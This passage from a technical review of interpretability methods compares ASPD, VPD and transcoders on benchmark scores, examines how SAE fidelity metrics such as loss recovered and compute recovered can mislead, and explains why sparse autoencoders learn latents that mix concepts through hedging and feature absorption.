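Here each u and v define a rank-one subcomponent, as in VPD, but an SAE on the residual stream sets g to either 0 or 1. The SAE reconstructs the activation h as ĥ, with about 32 latents on per token. Subcomponent 7 is on exactly when latent 7 is on. Suppose latent 7 represents "the token after a name". If it is on and v₇ · x is 2, the subcomponent adds 2u₇ to the prediction. The subcomponent adds nothing when the latent is off, however large v₇ · x is.

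A transcoder trained on a single matrix is a special case in which v also decides whether the subcomponent is on and there is no second reconstruction term. Cao and colleagues use this as one comparison, and they also trained VPD with and without ASPD's matrix-output term added to its loss.

The tests used one matrix from each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen3-8B. Each method trained on 2 billion tokens. In the interpretability test, a language model saw four texts that activate one subcomponent and an intruder that activates a different one, and had to pick the intruder. Random guessing scores 0.2. The editing test subtracted selected subcomponents from the real weights to change one chosen latent of a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE). The editing score is the share of the change that fell on that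 latent, divided by the share for randomly chosen subcomponents, so a score of 1 is no better than random.

| Method | Intruder: GPT-2 | Intruder: Gemma | Intruder: Qwen | Editing: GPT-2 | Editing: Gemma | Editing: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder on one matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
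| VPD with matrix-output term | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

VPD's subcomponents were also redundant on Gemma. On average, a pair of them shared 44% of the token types they responded to, compared with 3% for ASPD.

On Qwen, ASPD's editing score is much higher than the transcoder's, mainly because its random edits are less precise. Deliberate edits were about equally precise, with only 5.3% of the total change falling on the target latent for ASPD and 5.0% for the transcoder.

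The comparison may also be unfair to VPD. Cao and colleagues used the same VPD loss weights for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues say that the importance penalty and both learning rates usually need extensive tuning for a new model. Counting a subcomponent as active only when its importance exceeds 0.1 raised VPD's intruder score on GPT-2 to 0.53, level with the transcoder. Neither this threshold nor a version that adjusted the sparsity penalty automatically helped much on the two larger models, Gemma and Qwen. VPD clearly failed on both with these settings, but testing one set of loss weights doesn't show that it must fail on models of that size.

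Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 subcomponents. They used it to study how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had already identified the attention heads involved, including some that steer later heads away from the repeated name. ASPD found a pair of query and key subcomponents in one of these heads, and removing the pair from the weights largely suppressed the head's attention to the repeated name. Other parts were less specific than the known mechanism. One responded to any token after a name, whereas the known mechanism depends on which name it was.

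### Is the local signal responsible?

The simplest test of the argument for a local signal is to add the matrix-output term to VPD and change as little else as possible. This raised the intruder score by 0.06 on GPT-2, 0.05 on Gemma and 0.02 on Qwen. These gains are small compared with the gap between VPD and ASPD. In another variant, Cao and colleagues also removed the ablation losses, which left no signal from the final prediction. That variant scored between 0.27 and 0.30.

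VPD's only problem therefore can't be that it has to learn through the later layers. ASPD also differs from VPD in its sparsity rule, its simpler importance function and its use of an SAE to tie each subcomponent to a direction in the residual stream. On Gemma, ASPD did far better than the transcoder, although both train on the matrix's output. This suggests that separating the SAE's role from the subcomponent's helps on some matrices. On Qwen, the transcoder did just as well without the SAE.

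A local squared error also counts errors that would have no effect on later layers, so Bushnaq and colleagues leave such a term out of VPD.

### What ASPD gives up

ASPD has neither VPD's weight-sum condition nor its ablation losses. Its subcomponents are rank-one matrices, but they need not be pieces of W. Given the identity matrix from the pentagon example, ASPD could produce a separate part for each of the five features, a solution that SPD's masks and weight sum rule out.

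An editing test might not catch the problem. Subtracting the first of those five parts from the identity deletes the first feature and changes each neighbouring feature by only 31% of its length, so the edit is useful even though the part isn't a separate mechanism.

Real edits to the weights also apply to every token, including those where the subcomponent was supposedly off. VPD's training masks cover this case directly. Cao and colleagues' editing score averages changes only over tokens where a target latent is active, so it doesn't measure damage on other tokens.

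Adding VPD's losses to the transcoder had mixed success at best. On Qwen, the weight-sum loss lowered the intruder score from 0.60 to 0.36, and a random version of the ablation loss lowered it to 0.22, close to chance. Editing scores mostly fell too. The ablation loss may simply be hard to train. It also switches on about half of the inactive subcomponents, adding thousands to the 32 or so that should be active. An ordinary transcoder never has to make those extra subcomponents harmless, and its readable parts may depend on the rest staying off. In VPD with the matrix-output term, by contrast, the ablation losses helped editing. Removing them reduced the share of the change that reached the target latent in all three models, from 2.1% to 0.1% on Qwen.

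Cao and colleagues still think the ablation loss could be valuable because it could produce parts that people can edit in any combination. They aren't sure such parts exist in a large model, and they leave trying to build the loss into ASPD for later work.

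## How fidelity is scored after training

When Bushnaq and colleagues run their small language model with only the subcomponents that VPD marks as important, its cross-entropy rises from 2.71 to 2.94. This means the probability it typically gives to the correct token falls by about a fifth. It's hard to tell from the raw increase whether the result is good, so researchers usually convert it to a percentage. One common conversion gives about 97%, and another gives 11.8%.

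### Loss recovered

SAE papers often compare the reconstruction with having no activation at all. As *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) sets it out, this takes three runs of the target model on the same text: one unmodified, one with the reconstruction inserted, and one with the activation set to zero. The three cross-entropies give

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_recon) / (L_zero − L_original)

The score is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged, and 0 if it raises the loss as much as zeroing the activation does. It equals 1 − (L_reconstruction − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original), where each L is the loss with the activation reconstructed, left as is, or zeroed. If zeroing the activation raises the loss enough, even a large increase from the reconstruction barely lowers the score.

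For the VPD result, suppose the loss would be 10 with every decomposed matrix set to zero. Loss recovered is then (10 − 2.94)/(10 − 2.71) = 7.06/7.29, or about 97%. The same decomposition would score 93% if that baseline loss were 6, and almost 99% if it were 20.

A less severe baseline replaces the activation with its average over many texts instead of with zero. The average carries no information about the current text, but it is closer to what the later layers normally receive, so the loss usually rises less and the reconstruction gets a lower score. Variance explained also uses this kind of baseline.

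Zeroing an activation can produce a higher loss than guessing at random. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports a loss of 2.29 for the intact Qwen2.5-3B, 15.98 with the residual stream zeroed at layer 12, and 23.30 with it zeroed at layer 24. Giving equal probability to all of the model's roughly 152,000 tokens would produce a loss of 11.9. If zeroing counts as 0% of the loss recovered and the intact model as 100%, this uniform guess recovers 30% at layer 12 and 54% at layer 24.

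A score that sounds good can therefore mean severe damage. Mendoza-Smith's SAEs save memory by allowing only a few nonzero numbers in each decoder direction. With seven per direction, the SAE for Qwen2.5-3B has 1/293 as many decoder values as an ordinary SAE and 84% of the ordinary SAE's loss-recovered score. Even if the ordinary SAE were perfect, the sparser one would raise CE by 2.2 at layer 12, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about a ninth of its original value.

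Good SAEs have similar loss recovered scores, just below 1. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs for Qwen3-8B and reports a loss recovered of 0.984 with a data budget of 5 million and 0.989 with 500 million. These scores differ by only 0.005, but the unrecovered part shrank from 0.016 to 0.011, so the CE increase was about 30% smaller. On spurious correlation removal, a practical test, the same SAEs did worse with more data, and the score fell from 0.282 to 0.180.

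The score can exceed 1. *ScopeSAE* (2026), a method that selects which layer to reconstruct, reaches 1.03 with 64 active latents because the model predicts text better with the reconstruction than with its own activations. The selection rule uses the correct next token, which could explain the gain, but the loss was still 0.206 below the original when the rule used the model's own top prediction instead. Either way, a lower loss means the model's predictions have changed, so a score above 1 is a sign of mismatch with the original model.

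### Pretraining compute recovered

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, objected that even very poor reconstructions score well against a zero baseline. They suggested measuring how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. When they inserted an SAE with 16 million latents at one layer of GPT-4, loss recovered was 98.2%, but the resulting loss was what a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would reach.

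Bushnaq and colleagues get a similar figure, *pretraining compute recovered*, from the target model's training curve. A value of 11.8% means the decomposed model predicts text as well as the target did after 11.8% of its training. They tried several ways of masking the subcomponents, always leaving out the remainders. The last column of the table below adds loss recovered, using the assumed baseline of 10.

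| Which subcomponents stay on | Cross-entropy | Compute recovered | Loss recovered if L_zero = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, undecomposed | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.2% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 96.8% |
| Those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% | 96.7% |
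| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% | 96.2% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 95.7% |

Compute recovered falls so quickly because a language model's loss falls quickly early in training and very slowly later on. The last small improvements take most of the compute, so losing them removes most of the score. The scale is therefore extremely sensitive near the top, where a rise in loss of about 0.01 lowers the score by 17.6 percentage points. Further down, a rise from 2.94 to 3.02 lowers it by only 3.8 points.

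A model that has done an eighth of its training lacks whatever it would have learned later. A decomposition with the same average loss may be missing any part of what the finished model does, including things the model learned early. The 11.8% therefore doesn't measure the share of the model's mechanisms that the decomposition has captured.

Bushnaq and colleagues think VPD's 8 to 27% compares favourably with the 10% for the GPT-4 SAE, since VPD decomposes every layer and the SAE replaced activations at only one. But the 27% comes from random masks, which leave about half of the unneeded weight in place, while an SAE's inactive latents stay off, so the fairer range for VPD is 8.0 to 11.8%.

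Even that comparison assumes, as Bushnaq and colleagues note, that the two target models used their training compute about equally efficiently. The small model saw about 52 billion tokens, or nearly 800 per weight, while a common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20. Its loss was probably falling very slowly by the end of training, so even a small rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in equivalent compute, which puts VPD at a disadvantage. OpenAI hasn't published the corresponding figures for GPT-4.

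The two papers also use different reference models. Gao and colleagues compare with a model trained with less compute, and Bushnaq and colleagues compare with the target model partway through its training. A model partway through a long run is usually somewhat worse than one that completed a shorter run, because training typically ends by lowering the learning rate. Reaching a given loss therefore takes more compute in the unfinished run, which raises VPD's percentage. There are biases in both directions and the models differ greatly in size, so we can infer little from the similar percentages about which decomposition is better.

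### VPD against transcoders

Any fidelity score also depends on how many parts the decomposition may use, and there is more than one way to count them. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their model at once and compared VPD with per-layer transcoders and CLTs. They plotted the CE increase against three counts:

- active latents per encoder for the transcoders, and active subcomponents per weight matrix for VPD
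- active parts per reconstructed MLP output, which adjusts for a CLT latent writing to several layers and for VPD splitting two matrices in each MLP layer
- the total number of weights in the active parts

The choice can make a large difference. In this model, a per-layer transcoder latent consists of 1,536 numbers, 768 for reading and 768 for writing, while a VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840. If 20 latents are active in each encoder and 20 subcomponents in each matrix, the transcoder uses about 31,000 numbers per MLP layer, and VPD uses about 154,000 across the layer's two matrices.

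VPD had the smaller CE increase at a given sparsity on all three counts. But the transcoders were trained on squared error at each layer, while VPD was trained on the final predictions, which the test measures. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably unfair to the transcoders, so they also trained versions of both types on the KL divergence of the final predictions.

When researchers train several transcoders together, they can feed each encoder either the *modified* residual stream, which contains the errors of the transcoders before it, or the *clean* one from an ordinary run of the target model. They can also replace a single layer and leave the others unchanged. A transcoder that copied its MLP layer's computation exactly would do about equally well in all three settings.

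The transcoders did well only in the setting they had trained in:

| Decomposition | Setting in training | CE increase in that setting | CE increase elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | Modified stream | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 on the clean stream |
| Per-layer transcoders | Clean stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 on the modified stream |
| Per-layer transcoders | One layer replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |
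| VPD | Random and adversarial masks | Not tested here | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three settings |

CLTs showed the same pattern. VPD's lead therefore disappears when the transcoders train on the final output and face the same setting in the test. On the clean stream, for example, per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents raised cross-entropy by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. (VPD's figures here are higher than its 0.23 in the masking table, even though that test also masked the attention matrices. The two sets of numbers come from different tests and shouldn't be mixed.)

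Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders learn to compensate for each other's errors. If an early transcoder's output is always slightly too small, a later one can learn to add the missing amount. On the clean stream nothing is missing, so the correction becomes an error. This explains the results well, and it means a low CE increase in one setting is poor evidence that each transcoder imitates its own layer.

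It is less clear why VPD is stable. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that its parts come from the model's own weights, and that its masks expose it during training to many different partial replacements, some of which resemble the test settings. Each transcoder was trained in only one setting. Training a transcoder in all three would help show how much of VPD's stability comes from the varied training.

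The training objective also affects how reproducible the parts are. Per-layer transcoders trained from different random seeds had an average similarity of 0.81 when trained on squared error, but only 0.44 when trained on the final output. For CLTs, the similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.35. VPD's 0.48 is slightly better than either type of transcoder achieved when trained on a comparable objective.

Under random masks, VPD reconstructed the target's hidden activations fairly well without being trained to. Its error was 0.41, compared with 0.33 when Bushnaq and colleagues added that error to the loss.

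### When variance explained and loss disagree

For SAEs of one design at one layer, reconstruction error often indicates how much they damage the model's final predictions. When Gao and colleagues kept the number of active latents fixed and varied only the dictionary size, both the KL divergence and the CE increase followed a clean power law in the squared error. This relationship did not always hold when they changed the number of active latents after training. It also depended on the SAE design, since TopK SAEs did less damage than other types at the same squared error.

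Explained variance and the CE increase can diverge across layers and modules. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of every layer of two Qwen3 models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the SAEs explained a substantial share of the variance in almost every layer and module. But for the residual stream and MLP outputs, the CE increase was small in the first two layers, much larger in the next few, and then gradually smaller again.

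Raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on variance explained, but it generally reduced the CE increase. Someone who looked only at variance explained would conclude that the extra active latents helped little. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the two scores ranked the attention and MLP SAEs in opposite orders.

He et al. suggest that errors in attention outputs do more harm because attention depends more on context. Part of the disagreement may have a simpler explanation, which is that variance explained measures each activation's error relative to that activation's own variance and doesn't show how large the error is for the rest of the model. For example, if the residual stream has a variance of 10,000 and an MLP output has a variance of 100, SAEs that explain 80% of each leave squared errors of 2,000 and 20.

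The same SAE can have very different variance scores depending on how researchers process the activations. Delisle and Tan checked several public collections of SAEs by dividing the unexplained fraction of variance outside PC1, the dominant direction, by the overall unexplained fraction. A ratio near 1 means that including PC1 does little to improve the overall score. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the ratio was 1.03 on the normalised activations it was trained on, but 10.9 after they converted the same reconstructions back to the original scale.

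Which tokens they included mattered even more. For Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, the ratio was between 92 and 220 at the layers they tested, but it fell to about 1.03 when they removed the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. These SAEs had trained without extreme activations, so the filtered score better measures what the SAEs learned. The unfiltered score shows how well they would do on all the tokens a user might enter.

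### A certificate for new text

These scores all describe a particular test set. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens*, propose a certificate that also covers new text from the same source. It is an upper bound on the target model's average loss, calculated from the model with the SAE inserted:

target's loss ≤ loss with the SAE + average change in loss + D × mismatch rate + sampling margin

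The average change uses the absolute difference for each text, so improvements on some texts can't cancel damage on others. The mismatch rate is how often a new text activates latents that were never active in an earlier calibration sample. D is the largest possible change in loss, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal keep it finite by mixing the model's predictions half and half with a uniform guess. The sampling margin shrinks as the number of test texts grows. They call the certificate informative if the bound is below the loss of a purely uniform guess.

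For Llama-3-8B, that limit is 16.97 bits, and D has almost the same value. (A bit is about 0.69 of the units used so far.) With an SAE at layer 30, the first three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05, which total about 7.17 bits, below the limit. At layer 4 they are 15.71, 10.42 and 0.15. Their total of about 26.3 bits is above the limit, so no amount of test data could make the certificate informative.

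Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal could never certify layers 4, 8, 12 and 16. Under a stricter version of the bound, which has to hold for every possible pool of latents of the same size, certifying layer 20 took 450,000 test texts, while layer 30 took only 10,000. The SAEs at later layers reconstructed their activations better, and the layers after them also amplified the errors less. But GPT-2 small showed much less variation between layers.

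However, an SAE can do considerable damage and still get an informative certificate. The damage enters the bound twice, through the loss with the SAE and through the average change. Leaving aside mismatches and sampling, Llama's certificate is informative whenever the SAE raises the loss by less than half the gap between the target's loss of 5.29 bits and the loss of a uniform guess. That threshold is roughly a loss recovered of 50%, with a uniform guess as the baseline. Even at layer 30, the model with the SAE agreed with the original's top prediction only 67% of the time.

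Failing to get a certificate is also not fully conclusive. Layer 16 missed the limit by only 0.08 bits, and mismatches contributed 0.88 bits. At layer 30, a calibration sample eight times as large cut the mismatch rate from 25% to 0.3%, so more calibration data might be enough to certify layer 16. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also applied their own TopK rule to all the SAEs, whether or not they had been trained with one. At layer 4, the top predictions agreed on fewer than 1% of tokens, which could mean that the rule doesn't suit that SAE.

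### What an average over tokens hides

The certificate, like every score in this section, concerns an average. Suppose one decomposition raises the loss by 0.01 on every token, and another changes nothing on 99.9% of tokens but raises the loss by 10 on the rest. Both have a CE increase of 0.01. The first would be hard to notice on any token, but the second makes the correct token about 22,000 times less likely on one token in a thousand.

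If the behaviour is rarer still, even a total failure barely changes the average. A failure that adds 8 to the loss on one token in 10,000 raises the average by 0.0008, which would be lost to rounding in VPD's cross-entropy table. Training losses are averages too, so they are just as insensitive to rare failures. Most of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on artificial data, for example, missed almost all of the rare features.

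A small test set may not contain a rare behaviour at all. Mendoza-Smith measures reconstruction error on 5,000 held-out tokens, and a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tokens is more likely than not to be absent from that sample. The billion tokens held out by He et al. should contain about 100,000 instances, but these would still have little effect on the average error.

Even a large sample can leave out a behaviour if the wrong kind of text is chosen. The SAEs from He and colleagues are for models tuned to follow instructions, but their fidelity scores come from educational web pages. Gao and colleagues use passages of 64 tokens, so their scores can't show whether an SAE preserves anything that depends on text more than 64 tokens back. To find out whether a decomposition covers a particular rare behaviour, researchers have to collect texts in which the target model shows that behaviour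 and report the score on those texts separately.

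## Why the best reconstruction tends to mix concepts

Researchers usually rank SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0. This makes sense only if an SAE with the right latents would rank well. In toy models, where researchers choose the concepts themselves, such an SAE often does worse than one whose latents mix several concepts.

### Polysemanticity as a third quantity

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, treat an SAE as a way of sending messages between a sender and a receiver who each have a copy of the trained SAE. The sender encodes an activation and transmits only the values of the active latents, which the receiver decodes. The *rate* is the size of the message, measured by L0, and the *distortion* is the squared error of the reconstruction. Neither depends on what the latents mean. Similarly, a compressed image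 can be small and numerically close to the original but still look bad.

Mencattini and colleagues therefore add polysemanticity as a third quantity. To define it, they assume that there is a list of true concepts, each with its own direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. The measure is

P = average over all latents of (1 − c²)

where c is the latent's cosine similarity with the true concept it matches best. A latent that points along a single concept scores 0. One that combines two perpendicular concepts equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each and scores 0.5, and one that combines four scores 0.75. The measure ignores other faults, so an SAE in which every latent copies the same concept gets a perfect 0.

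### Two concepts that always occur together

Suppose that concept A has direction (1, 0) and concept B has direction (0, 1), and that both are present on 20% of inputs and absent on the rest. The activation is then (1, 1) on 20% of inputs and (0, 0) otherwise. An SAE could represent this in three ways:

| Latents | L0 | Squared error | L0 plus error | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mixed latent that writes (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
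| Two pure latents | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| One pure latent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the training loss is the error plus λ times L0, the totals are 0.2λ, 0.4λ and 0.2 + 0.2λ, so the mixed latent has the lowest loss at any positive λ. An L1 penalty also favours it because, with directions of length one, the mixed latent has an activation of 1.41, while the activations of the two pure latents sum to 2.

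Both pure solutions obey a law that Mencattini and colleagues prove for monosemantic SAEs:

error + L0 = expected number of active concepts

Here that number is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Each time a pure latent turns on for a concept that is present, it adds 1 to L0 and removes 1 from the squared error, so the sum of the two stays the same. (The law excludes SAEs that turn on latents for absent concepts or use two latents for the same concept.) The mixed latent removes 2 from the error for each 1 it adds to L0, so its sum is only 0.2.

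### What the theorems assume

The monotonicity theorem concerns the lowest L0 an SAE can reach while keeping its error and polysemanticity below chosen limits. Making the polysemanticity limit stricter can't lower this minimum, because every SAE that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one. For the same reason, it can't lower the minimum error at a fixed limit on L0.

This follows from the definitions alone, without any assumption about the data, so it establishes very little. The same would hold for any other property in place of polysemanticity, such as the share of latents with an odd index number. It also allows pure latents to reconstruct as well as mixed ones, as they would if A and B never occurred together and the SAE had a latent for each. That case is an exception to Mencattini and colleagues' claim that monosemanticity is "never a free lunch".

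The *rate-tax theorem* puts a number on the cost. Take the lowest error that any SAE can reach within an L0 limit k, and suppose that no monosemantic SAE within that limit does as well. Let δ be the largest error among the monosemantic SAEs that do match it by using more latents. Then each of them satisfies

L0 ≥ expected number of active concepts − δ > k

In the example, k is 0.2 and the best error is 0, so δ is also 0 and the bound is 0.4, which equals the L0 of the two pure latents. The theorem's premise already includes the claim that monosemantic SAEs need a higher L0, so the theorem only adds the size of the difference, which comes from the law above.

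The law and the tax both depend on three strong assumptions: the concepts are perpendicular, each concept is either absent or present at strength 1, and each latent reads and writes whole concepts instead of fractions of them. Perpendicular concepts can't outnumber the dimensions, so the exact numbers don't apply to superposition, which is the reason for using SAEs. The general pattern still held in a simulation with 20 concepts in six dimensions. When Mencattini and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with an added penalty on polysemanticity, purer latents came with a higher error or a higher L0.

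### How often concepts have to occur together

Concepts don't have to occur together every time for mixing to pay. Suppose there are three concepts, A, B and C, but only two latents, and that the best pure SAE represents B and C. Another option is to keep the latent for C and use the other for A and B combined, turning it on only when both are present. Compared with the pure SAE, this removes an error of 1 when A and B occur together and adds an error of 1 when B occurs without A. So if both latents may be active at once, mixing gives a lower error exactly when

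probability of A and B together > probability of B without A

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that whether mixing concepts improves reconstruction depends on how often they occur together, not on how strongly they correlate. If A and B are independent and each is present on 60% of inputs, they occur together on 36%, and B occurs without A on 24%. Mixing them gives the better reconstruction even though they are uncorrelated. But if A is present on 5% of inputs, B on 10% and both on 4%, then B occurs without A on 6%, and mixing them gives the worse reconstruction despite a correlation of 0.54.

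This partly contradicts *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), which attributes the mixing, or *hedging*, to correlation between concepts when an SAE trained on squared error has too few latents. Part of the disagreement probably arises because Mencattini and colleagues set b, the constant vector that SAEs add to every reconstruction, to zero. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent on two independent concepts, the latent learned only the more common one, and b included 0.2 of the other, which was present on 20% of inputs. Since b already supplied the average amount of the second concept, mixing some of it into the latent would not have reduced the error. Most real SAEs have such a constant, so correlation may better predict when they mix concepts.

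Mixing appeared once the concepts were related. In one test, the second concept occurred only with the first, on 20% of the first one's appearances. If a latent writes the same vector every time the first concept appears, the pure direction has an average squared error of 0.2 on those inputs. Adding 0.2 of the second concept lowers this to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The trained latent added slightly more, about 0.25. A stronger L1 penalty didn't reduce the mixing, because the mixture didn't make the latent turn on more often. If the second concept was less likely when the first was present, the latent included a negative amount of it.

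Researchers looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs, continuing training, and measuring how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones. An old latent that had contained part of a concept should drop that part once the concept has its own latent. The movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even with 65,536 it stayed above a baseline that used randomly chosen directions. Random directions may overlap less with real activations than trained ones do, so a small excess in the widest SAEs isn't conclusive.

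Mencattini and colleagues infer that avoiding the trade-off requires different training data, not a different architecture or optimiser. But data that separate the concepts only some of the time may not be enough. Suppose A and B occur together on 20% of inputs and each occurs alone on another 5%. An SAE with one latent for each concept has no error and an L0 of 0.5. An SAE with three latents, one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both, also has no error, but its L0 is 0.3. As long as there are spare latents, giving a common combination its own latent reduces L0.

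### A specific latent that takes over a general one

Feature absorption is a case of this that can occur even with a latent for every concept. It happens when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) reproduced it with four perpendicular concepts and four latents. One concept was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly.

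They then changed one of the rarer concepts so that it appeared only with the common one. The latent for the common concept now turned off whenever the rarer one was present, and the rarer concept's latent wrote both concepts' directions. Reconstruction stayed perfect, and L0 for this pair fell from 0.30 to 0.25. The sparsity penalty favours mixing here, since the mixed and unmixed solutions have the same squared error.

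The same thing happens in SAEs for real language models. Chanin and colleagues studied how Gemma-2-2B completes prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. But it doesn't activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, activates instead.

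Latent 1085, the "short" latent, had only about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction, which they had found with a linear classifier. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting it to zero affected the model's choice of letter far more than zeroing any other latent. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from it, setting it to zero had almost no effect. The "short" latent therefore contained the missing first-letter information, and the model was using it.

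To measure how common this is, they looked for tokens on which the linear classifier was right but none of the SAE's latents for that letter activated. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and pointed at least slightly along the letter's direction. The *absorption rate* is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the classifier identified correctly.

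Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. Their metric probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the general concept or the main latent is only weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point attention has moved the first letter to the position where the model answers.

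They distinguish absorption from ordinary *feature splitting*, in which a wider SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, one SAE had one latent for tokens starting with lowercase L and another for uppercase L. Together the two still covered the concept of starting with L, so splitting need not be a fault. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent seems to have a simple meaning until someone checks the tokens where it should fire but doesn't.

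Hedging and absorption also make it hard to choose a dictionary size, because hedging is worse in narrow SAEs and absorption is worse in wide ones. Matryoshka SAEs, which train the first latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, reduce absorption but hedge more. *C²R* (Jin, Wang et al.) attributes splitting and absorption to the fact that an SAE can assign the same concept to different latents on different inputs, and proposes a penalty that encourages consistency.

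### Too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every concept and still learn latents that mix concepts if its L0 is too low. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a toy model with five perpendicular concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so the average input contained two. One of the five was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly.

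They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four concepts each gained a component of the shared concept. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might include a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together.

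A larger toy model had 50 concepts, with an average of 11 present in each input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared a trained SAE with one whose directions they had set to the true concepts, both with an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the SAE with the true directions. The law for monosemantic SAEs predicts an error of 11 − 5 = 6 if every concept has strength 1. The error of the SAE with the true directions was probably lower than this because the strengths varied and it kept the strongest concepts.

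At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct SAE, although their latents barely resembled the true concepts. A researcher who compared reconstruction errors at these values of L0 would reject the correct dictionary. When the L0 was 11, training found the correct dictionary by itself. Some latents also mixed concepts at an L0 of 18, but many stayed correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent.

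The correct dictionary isn't a good explanation at an L0 of 5 either, because it leaves out about six of the eleven concepts on a typical input. The result shows that comparing errors at a fixed L0 is misleading if that L0 is below the number of concepts present, not that correct latents reconstruct badly in general.

Nobody knows that number for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the dot products between the decoder directions and ordinary activations. Most concepts are absent from any one input, so a pure latent's dot product should usually be close to zero. A mixed latent contains parts of many concepts, so it should overlap with more inputs. Their method ranks the dot products and takes one value partway down the list. In the toy model, this value was lowest at an L0 of 11.

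Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the method to BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the value rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 concept-detection tasks also peaked at an L0 of about 200. They conclude that most SAEs in common use are too sparse, since many public ones have an L0 below 100.

The agreement between the two measurements is good evidence that a very low L0 does harm, but weaker evidence that there is a single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma, some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the best value may differ between latents. The absorption experiments also suggest that no single L0 is best. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs for the same model, the cleanest first-letter latents came from those with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first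 half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second. Those SAEs have a different design, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a researcher relying on the first-letter task would choose a much lower L0 than one relying on the broader set.

### Weighting the squared error

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (ICLR 2026), Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to fix the distance term itself. They study a simplified SAE with no constants and no sparsity penalty, whose encoder and decoder use the same directions. For certain regular arrangements of concepts, they derive an optimal solution in which every latent points along a true concept, though its activation values can still be wrong.

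In one example, three concepts share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the last two mostly cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The latents then have values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reconstruct the activation exactly. But the second concept, which was the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. Unlike the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty, this happens without any penalty. The problem disappears only when concepts are so rare that almost no input contains more than one.

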